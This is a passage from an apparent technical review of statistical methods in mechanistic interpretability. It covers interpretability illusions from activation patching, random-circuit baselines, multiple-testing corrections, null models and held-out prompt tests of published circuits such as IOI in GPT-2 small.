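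| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch succeeds although neither of its units normally affects the output. The difference in the first unit between the two inputs determines the size of the patch, but the patch adds the same amount to both units. The second unit becomes 2, a value it never takes on a real input to this network.

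Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They patched between prompts that differed in which name came first, using one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to IOI. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% generally means that the average logit difference favours the wrong name.

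| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that has no effect on the layer's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries, though it may still affect other heads. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference substantially, but most of that effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the logit difference.

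Such directions may be common, because the MLP converts 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

### The reply and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that in the toy network, even the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose effects on the output cancel. Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

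The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling each remainder to length 1 does not help, because both remainders point in the same direction and both patches then give 5. The test can be more informative in a real MLP, which has many outputs instead of one, but the example shows it is not decisive.

Wu and colleagues also question the IOI evidence because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the right answer's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. The fall on IOI was not trivial, though, because reducing an average logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7% lowers the odds in favor of the right answer from about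 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and three effects of this size would reverse the answer.

The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that a larger GPT-2 model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it could succeed just by returning the source's answer. Their IOI tests, by contrast, used new names and sentence templates.

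The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues obtained similar results for IOI, where patches in the MLP changed 4% of answers and patches in the residual stream changed 70%. They disagree about the MLP result, which Makelov and colleagues attribute to a pathway that only the patch activates, and Wu and colleagues to how the network distributes information across its neurons. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction the genuine one. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

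Researchers have since studied when and how often such patches mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including DAS, moved activations away from those in normal runs. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway. Christopher Potts contributed to both this study and the reply.

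In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. An activation's distance from its nearest normal neighbour did not identify these cases. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

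Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later neurons back into the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This test scored at least 0.82 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. DAS often relied on the more visible pathways. When these were present during training on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them.

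Hidden pathways seem much rarer in models without planted ones. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the genuine direction in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement involved possible hidden pathways. These figures do not settle the original dispute, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream rather than the MLP activations, where Makelov and colleagues expect the problem.

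### What an absent or present effect supports

If ablating a head has no effect, the model can perform the task without it, at least on those prompts and with that replacement for the head's output, but the intact model may still use the head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes the Hydra effect as overdetermination, in which several pathways can each produce the behaviour on their own. Ruling out a head therefore requires evidence that its direct effect is small and that ablating it still makes no difference when likely backup heads are ablated too.

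If a patch changes the answer, the model can respond to the patched activation, but it may not produce that activation on ordinary prompts. Patching a whole head with its output from a matched prompt is relatively strong evidence that the head carries the relevant information, because the head does produce that output. A trained direction needs more evidence, which the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small has. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it closely matches the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

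## Comparing with random heads, random circuits and untrained networks

A similarity score means little without the scores of random directions for comparison, and ablation results need a similar baseline. Removing almost any group of heads lowers performance somewhat, and a search through thousands of edges will usually find a set that scores well. Researchers repeat the test on randomly chosen components, or on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, to see how much of a result comes from the test itself.

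### What a random baseline must match

Suppose that ablating five heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 2, while ablating five heads drawn at random from the whole model lowers it by 0.2 on average. The chosen heads clearly matter more than five arbitrary ones, but any five heads from the first two layers might have as large an effect, because every later layer receives those layers' output. Drawing the random heads from the same two layers tests that explanation. Matching the random components to the candidate circuit on each further property rules out another alternative explanation.

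| Property matched | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Number | Removing this many components always does this much damage |
| Type | The candidate includes a more powerful kind of component, such as a whole MLP layer among heads |
| Layer | Any components in these layers would matter as much, because so much depends on them |
| Size of output | Removing any output this large would disturb the residual stream as much |
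| Connectivity | Any edges that form complete paths from input to output would do as well |

The size of a head's output matters most with zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of that output. A matched baseline would use other heads whose outputs have a similar average norm.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares the candidate heads with a random set that has the same number of heads in each layer and shares none with the candidate. Xu also ablates all the heads in those layers to measure the total damage. One test used a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to recall a secret code word from earlier in a text. Ablating four heads in its first layer cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while ablating four other heads in the same layer left it unchanged.

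Connectivity matters when the circuit consists of edges. If a random set contains 1% of a model's edges, the chance that it contains all of a particular three-edge path is about one in a million. Most such sets carry almost nothing from the input to the output, so nearly any circuit from a competent search will beat them. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) make the comparison harder by building random circuits from complete paths. They take random walks from the embeddings to the output, adding the edges from each walk until the circuit is large enough.

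*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Because the sets matched the circuits only in size, this test is easy to pass. It would detect a search that had failed completely, but not one that had found a mediocre circuit.

### How many random sets to draw

The simplest way to turn such a comparison into a p-value is to rank the candidate among the random sets:

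p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and r is the number that do at least as well as the candidate. Adding 1 to each count includes the candidate itself, so p is at least 1/(B + 1), even when the candidate beats every random set.

| Random sets | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

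Xu tested clusters of co-active heads against five random sets, but reaching the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu considers one random set adequate where that set's effect is small, and recommends at least five where it is large or surprising. A fall from 0.96 to 0.20 is convincing when random sets cause no change, whatever the p-value. But the model has 16 heads per layer, so its first layer contains only 1,820 sets of four, and a researcher could test them all to find the cluster's exact rank.

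Five random sets are enough to calculate a z-score, but turning it into a probability requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how misleading that can be. The study examined a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, and found a circuit of six heads. With the other heads masked, the model scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two hundred random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125.

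The circuit is thus only 0.67 standard deviations above the average, but it beat 192 of the 200 random sets, which gives p = 9/201, or 0.045. The two figures differ because the random scores are far from normally distributed. No score can exceed 1, and a few very poor sets inflate the standard deviation. The rank is the better summary, and it shows that the circuit isn't unique. The model's 16 heads form 8,008 sets of six, and if 4% of them do at least as well, as in the sample, there are about 320 alternatives.

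The ranking formula is valid only if the researcher did not choose the candidate for its score on the same test. If a researcher measures ten arbitrary circuits and keeps the best, that circuit has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of landing in the top 5% of random circuits, even though it is as arbitrary as the others. The researcher can avoid this problem by testing the winner on fresh prompts or by comparing it with the best of ten random circuits instead of with single ones.

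### Correcting for thousands of tests

The problem grows when researchers test every component in a model. If no head in GPT-2 small has a real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 144 heads passes at 0.05 is about 99.94%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less. The last column below shows how many random comparisons each component would need before a rank-based p-value could pass.

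| Tested in GPT-2 small | Tests | Expected false positives at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold | Random comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 7 | 0.00035 | 2,879 |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 515 | 0.0000049 | 205,919 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 1,843 | 0.0000014 | 737,279 |

For neurons, the Bonferroni threshold is so strict that many real effects will miss it. A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further tests can tolerate a few mistakes, and may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

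1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit, and accept that component and all those before it.

Suppose the five smallest p-values among the 144 heads are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.0030. Their limits are 0.00035, 0.00069, 0.00104, 0.00139 and 0.00174. The first four pass and the fifth does not, so the procedure accepts four heads if no later p-value meets its limit. Bonferroni would accept only one. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways, but heads that compensate for one another may violate both conditions.

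Xu's data allow a rough calculation of the same kind. To estimate what attention scores arise by chance, Xu scored heads on their attention to a random position instead of the one that matters for induction, with 500 random draws per model. In Pythia 410M, 18.5% of heads had an induction score above the 99th percentile of the random scores. Chance would account for about 1% of heads, so perhaps one in 18 of those that passed is a false positive. The share of heads that passed ranged from 4.7% in OLMo 1B to 27.3% in OLMoE, and across the larger models it was correlated with how strongly heads attend to the first token. Some heads may therefore pass for reasons unrelated to induction, and no correction for chance can detect them.

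A correction for multiple tests has to count unpublished tests too. A researcher who tries 20 combinations of metric, prompts and threshold has run 20 tests, even if only the best result is published. No correction is needed when a researcher chooses one circuit in advance and tests it once.

### Five tests of six published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the usual criteria for a circuit into five statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits are known. One transformer reverses a sequence, and the other reports what share of the characters so far are "x". The other four circuits come from trained models: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Docstring in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model.

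Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. A circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins lies outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the complement's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence between the two, then shuffle the model's scores among the prompts to see how much dependence arises by chance.
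- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To create irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. A circuit fails if even one of its own edges has an effect that clearly exceeds fewer than 90% of these reference effects, after a Bonferroni correction.

The other two compare the circuit with random ones:

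- **Sufficiency.** The circuit should be more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits.
- **Partial necessity.** Ablating the circuit should do more damage than ablating at least 90% of random circuits.

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each of these comparisons. To pass at the 5% level, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% of all random circuits would beat at least 95 of the 100 in 5.8% of experiments and at least 96 in 2.4%. It would beat at least 90 in more than half of experiments. With fewer than 29 random circuits, even a circuit that beat them all would not pass.

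The percentages in the equivalence column show how often each circuit outscored the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Size of random circuits it beat | More damaging to ablate than random parts of its complement | More damaging to ablate than random parts of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (reversal) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
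| Compiled (share of "x") | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Pass | 30% of the model | Yes | No |

A pass in the first three columns means only that the test found no fault, and faults are harder to detect in a small sample. The induction data contained 40 text sequences, so the circuit's pass on independence (p = 0.67) may be partly due to low statistical power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real faults. The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by definition, because their scores are identical to the full model's.

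The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes. Failing the independence test also doesn't prove that the complement can do the task. Some prompts may be easier for both the model and the complement because one name is more common than the other, and that alone would make their scores correlate.

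The minimality test compares the effect of removing an edge with the effect of removing irrelevant edges. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison; they accepted a head if its removal had an effect of at least 1% under some condition. Some parts of the IOI circuit do not stand out from irrelevant edges. When Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with the least important, they could discard about 20% of the IOI circuit and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The model may still use those edges, because the test removes a single edge from an otherwise intact circuit and so also rejects an edge if a backup can take over its function.

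The main results list the Docstring circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the reference edges, and only the induction and compiled circuits pass.

The sufficiency results look strongest for IOI and Greater-Than, which beat random circuits containing 90% of the model, but this is an easier test to pass than the size of those circuits suggests. If each edge has a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit will contain all 50 edges of a small mechanism only about 0.5% of the time, and one missing edge may be enough to break the mechanism. Shi and colleagues found that a random circuit's chance of matching the candidate circuit's performance roughly followed its chance of containing the candidate, as one would expect if the candidate performs the task.

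The result of the partial necessity test depends on where the random circuits come from. Ablating each of the four discovered circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits from its complement, but Docstring failed when the random circuits could include its own edges. For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when activations were replaced with those from counterfactual prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablation is not enough by itself to judge a circuit, and that the four circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

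### Random edges in recent studies

Later studies have used random edges to test circuits in larger models. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of four models that distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing. For each prompt, they subtracted the average logit of about 450 inanimate nouns from that of about 450 nouns for people. They then used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference in this score between the two prompts.

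Random circuits with the same number of edges were less faithful by 87.6 percentage points in GPT-2 small, 93.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, 87.9 in Gemma 3 4B and 85.6 in Qwen 3 4B. Since the circuits being tested scored between 86% and 92%, the random ones must have scored about zero. They contained between 2% and 13% of the edges, so few of them can have included many complete paths.

A second control is more demanding because it compares the top-ranked edges with others that also scored as important. Punzo and colleagues ablated the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest and compared the effect with that of ablating 100 random sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200. They also tried consecutive groups of 20 from the same range.

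| Model | Faithfulness after ablating the top 20 edges | After the most damaging random set | After the most damaging consecutive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.758 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.764 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.749 | 0.583 |

None of the comparison sets had an effect close to that of the top 20 edges, so the model's dependence on those 20 is not typical of highly ranked edges. But the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer is among the most important edges in these circuits, and EAP-IG also ranks it highly for subject-verb agreement. Removing it might damage many behaviours, and a comparison with random edges from the same task cannot show whether it does.

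Circuits for a single prompt are harder to distinguish from random circuits, because there is only one answer to reproduce. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each multiple-choice question in a general-knowledge test. On the astronomy questions, the circuits needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama 3.2 1B before they outperformed randomly chosen edges. Without the random baseline, a researcher could have reported a 50,000-edge circuit that performed no better than randomly chosen edges.

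Wu and Barez improved the results by generating nine paraphrases of each question, building a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keeping the one that best reproduced the model's answer to the original. Their measure is 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly, and 0 when its error is at least as large as the change in the model's own score on the counterfactual question. The best of the ten circuits averaged about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

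A circuit chosen as the best of ten may have scored highest only by luck. Wu and Barez address this possibility for one IOI prompt by comparing 500-edge circuits built from the prompt and its variants with a circuit built from 1,000 prompts. All of these circuits shared 66 edges. Two random sets of 500 edges would share only about eight of GPT-2 small's 32,491, and several random sets would share almost none. The overlap shows that the search returns similar edges for similar prompts, but it does not show why one circuit scores higher than another. Choosing the best of ten random circuits in the same way would test that directly.

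### Networks without the mechanism

Random components still come from a trained model. For another kind of baseline, researchers run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" only for cases where the analysis still returns an explanation.

The correlations in the paper's random BERT model arose by chance. A simple probe trained on the model's activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, but this was not due to chance, because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations even after passing through random layers. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network had computed the sentiment.

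The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or is a chance finding among many tests | Repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly | Reporting how much remains unexplained |
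| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or reporting all the explanations |
| Estimand/claim mismatch | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Null models, in many cases |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Null models do little to address non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest of the four problems. For example, a circuit that includes only one of two redundant heads may outperform every random network and still omit half of the mechanism.

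A network with entirely random weights is only one possible null model. Others preserve more of the original, and so test narrower claims.

| Null model | What a difference from the original would show |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The finding depends on training |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above them | The layers add something that the embeddings lack |
| One block of layers random | The finding depends on what that block learned |
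| Activations rotated at random | The finding depends on particular neurons or directions |
| Partly trained model | The mechanism developed later in training |
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the labels at all |

The baseline has to suit the method. For example, rotating the activations makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its own weights to match, but it is a useful comparison for a claim about single neurons.

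### What survives the comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied null models to three well-known kinds of probing result, using the ranking formula with 100 randomised networks each time.

For sentiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on every layer of a trained BERT, using 1,000 film reviews. The probes all did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of the information about whether a word is a noun comes from the word itself, and random layers preserve it.

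The third experiment tested probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces in Pythia 160M. Researchers have taken such predictions as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The real model's final layers beat the random layers by about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so training the layers had added something. Compared with guessing, the effect had appeared to be about 100 standard deviations, but most of that came from the embeddings.

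With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. That is enough for a single layer, but testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 networks. Randomising weights requires no training, so most of the computation goes into repeating the analysis.

A fair comparison repeats the whole circuit search on each random network. Testing the original circuit in a random network would prove little, because its heads have no particular function there. Scores given as a percentage of the network's logit difference would also be meaningless, because that difference is close to zero in a random network. KL divergence avoids this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations even for random networks.

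Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. According to the same paper, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders recover apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. A feature that responds only to place names may therefore come from the text and the autoencoder rather than from anything the model learned. Training the same autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model would show how many such features to expect.

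### Finding a circuit for a nonsense task

Researchers can also keep the trained model and invent a behaviour it does not have, much as Hewitt and Liang did with random word labels. A replication of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tried this on models trained to have few connections. The replication confirmed that such models usually yield smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. It then examined the pruning method used to extract the circuits. This method learns which nodes to keep so that the remaining network does well on a task.

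In the ordinary task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita went out" and continues with "she", or with "he" if the name is a man's. About ten nodes were enough to do this well. In the nonsense version, the required continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The full model does not follow this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time.

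The nonsense circuit was three times as large, so size is somewhat informative. But one nonsense task is a single random draw, so it doesn't show how small a circuit for a nonexistent behaviour might be. Without the comparison, 30 nodes in a model with thousands would have looked like an impressively compact mechanism.

Pruning can also produce wrong circuits for real behaviours. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Every prompt used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers on prompts with two men or two women. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these same-gender prompts, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77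 reached a low error on the original prompts, but many of those produced circuits that scored close to zero on the same-gender prompts because they followed the second rule.

The final rescaling may partly explain this, because it enlarges whatever is left after pruning. A few nodes that contribute slightly to the right answer can then appear to produce it alone. With the rescaling held at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. These circuits also did better on the new prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

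## Held-out prompts and tests of specialisation

The same-gender prompts exposed the faulty pronoun circuits because nobody had used those prompts for pruning. Researchers choose a circuit's components using discovery prompts, then test the circuit on separate held-out prompts. This guards against choosing components that only happen to work on the discovery prompts. If the held-out prompts also differ from the discovery prompts in the right way, they can show whether the circuit works for the reason its discoverers give.

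### Why the same prompts cannot do both jobs

Suppose no head in GPT-2 small has any real effect on a task, and a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts. If the measured effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, each head's average has a standard error of 0.1. With independent, normally distributed errors, the five highest averages will have a mean of about 0.22 by chance, but the same five heads will average about zero on 100 fresh prompts.

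The exaggeration remains when some heads do matter. If the real effects and the errors are both normally distributed around zero, the share of a selected effect that survives on fresh prompts is:

surviving share = variance of real effects / (variance of real effects + variance of errors)

If the real effects also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the top five heads will have a measured average effect of about 0.31 but a real average of about 0.15. With 10,000 discovery prompts, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the real average is about 99% of the measured one. Separate prompts matter most when the discovery set is small, as it often is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each ACDC search used 256 prompts for the smallest model and only 64 for the largest.

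Statisticians call it double dipping when researchers use the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about the practice to the 1940s and quotes Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows how to avoid favouring heads that do well by chance when a study involves several choices. It examines a stage of training at which a language model does worse than chance because it scores a repeated name above the correct one. To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced the output of each head on one set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement helped the correct name. They ranked these heads on a second set, fixed the list, and only then measured the effect on a third. Ranking needs its own set because it can favour heads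 that do well by chance, just as the first selection can.

### Three kinds of held-out prompt

| Held-out prompts | Example for IOI | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts from the same templates | New names, places and objects | The choice of heads was partly luck |
| New templates or wording | Three people instead of two | The circuit depends on the form of the prompts |
| Prompts built to break the explanation | An added sentence that repeats "Mary" | The proposed algorithm is wrong or incomplete |

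New prompts from the same templates are the easiest held-out test to pass. A thousand prompts written from 15 templates contain only 15 different wordings, so a head that responds to one of those wordings will respond to it again in the new prompts.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested new wording on a larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name what one box contains. The variants of a task differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter but kept the same rule for the right answer. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with EAP-IG and another 200 to test it. They then ran each circuit on the test prompts of related variants, in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and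 Qwen2.5 7B.

A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The criterion depends on noise, not size, so even a modest shortfall counts as a failure. Some shortfalls were large. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time, so changing the prompts does not always break a circuit.

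When only one circuit in a pair transfers, it may contain the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. Four of the seven came from IOI, where researchers usually assume that a single circuit explains the whole behaviour.

When a discovery set mixes tasks that use different mechanisms, the search can return a circuit that combines them and still scores well. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the circuits found on each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks clearly did not share a circuit. The mixed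 circuit contained edges from both, and it would also have scored well on held-out prompts drawn from the same mixture.

### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts with added sentences, described earlier, are an example of prompts designed to make an explanation fail. The added sentences changed the full model's confidence as well as its error rate.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
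|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeating "John" (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeating "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating "Mary" hurt the model's performance, as the proposed algorithm predicts, but by less than it predicts. The algorithm would remove both names as candidates, leaving the model to guess. The model still preferred Mary on more than three quarters of the prompts, so something besides repetition must be helping it.

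Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result is evidence about what information the model uses, but many different sets of heads could use that information. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

### A circuit that outperformed its model

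Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts mention Mary a second time ("Mary was happy"), and their TripleIO prompts mention her a third time ("Mary sat on a bench"). They generated 200 prompts of each type and calculated faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's.

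| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the TripleIO prompts, the model's average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour of Mary, and the circuit's to about 24 to 1. If the circuit removed repeated names, it should have failed on these prompts, and if it removed the most frequent name, it should have answered "John". It did neither. The change to the prompts eliminated most of the model's preference for Mary but barely affected the circuit's.

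Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it. The published circuit includes the heads that detect repetition only at the position of the second "John". Their outputs at all other positions, including the second "Mary", are replaced with an average. This ablation removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, leaving only "John" marked as the name to suppress. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

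Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject. The original prompts don't reveal it, because "John" is the only repeated name and the circuit should focus on it. More prompts in that format would still have given a faithfulness near 0.9. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem on the new prompts either, since the circuit was almost always right, but comparing the two showed that the circuit did better than the full model.

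They are nevertheless optimistic about the heads, because searching for new circuits on the changed prompts turned up all the original heads again, with additional edges from the extra names. The new circuits shared 92% of their edges with the original for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. If they are right, the original list of heads generalises well, but the list of positions and edges does not, and neither does the three-step algorithm. A claim about a circuit can include any of these, so it helps to say which one a test supports.

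### The worst case

An average over held-out prompts can also hide failures on a few of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the model's. They drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 counterfactual prompts for each of three published circuits, and ran each circuit on all one million pairs. In each run, the edges outside the circuit carried values from the counterfactual prompt. The table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

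| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

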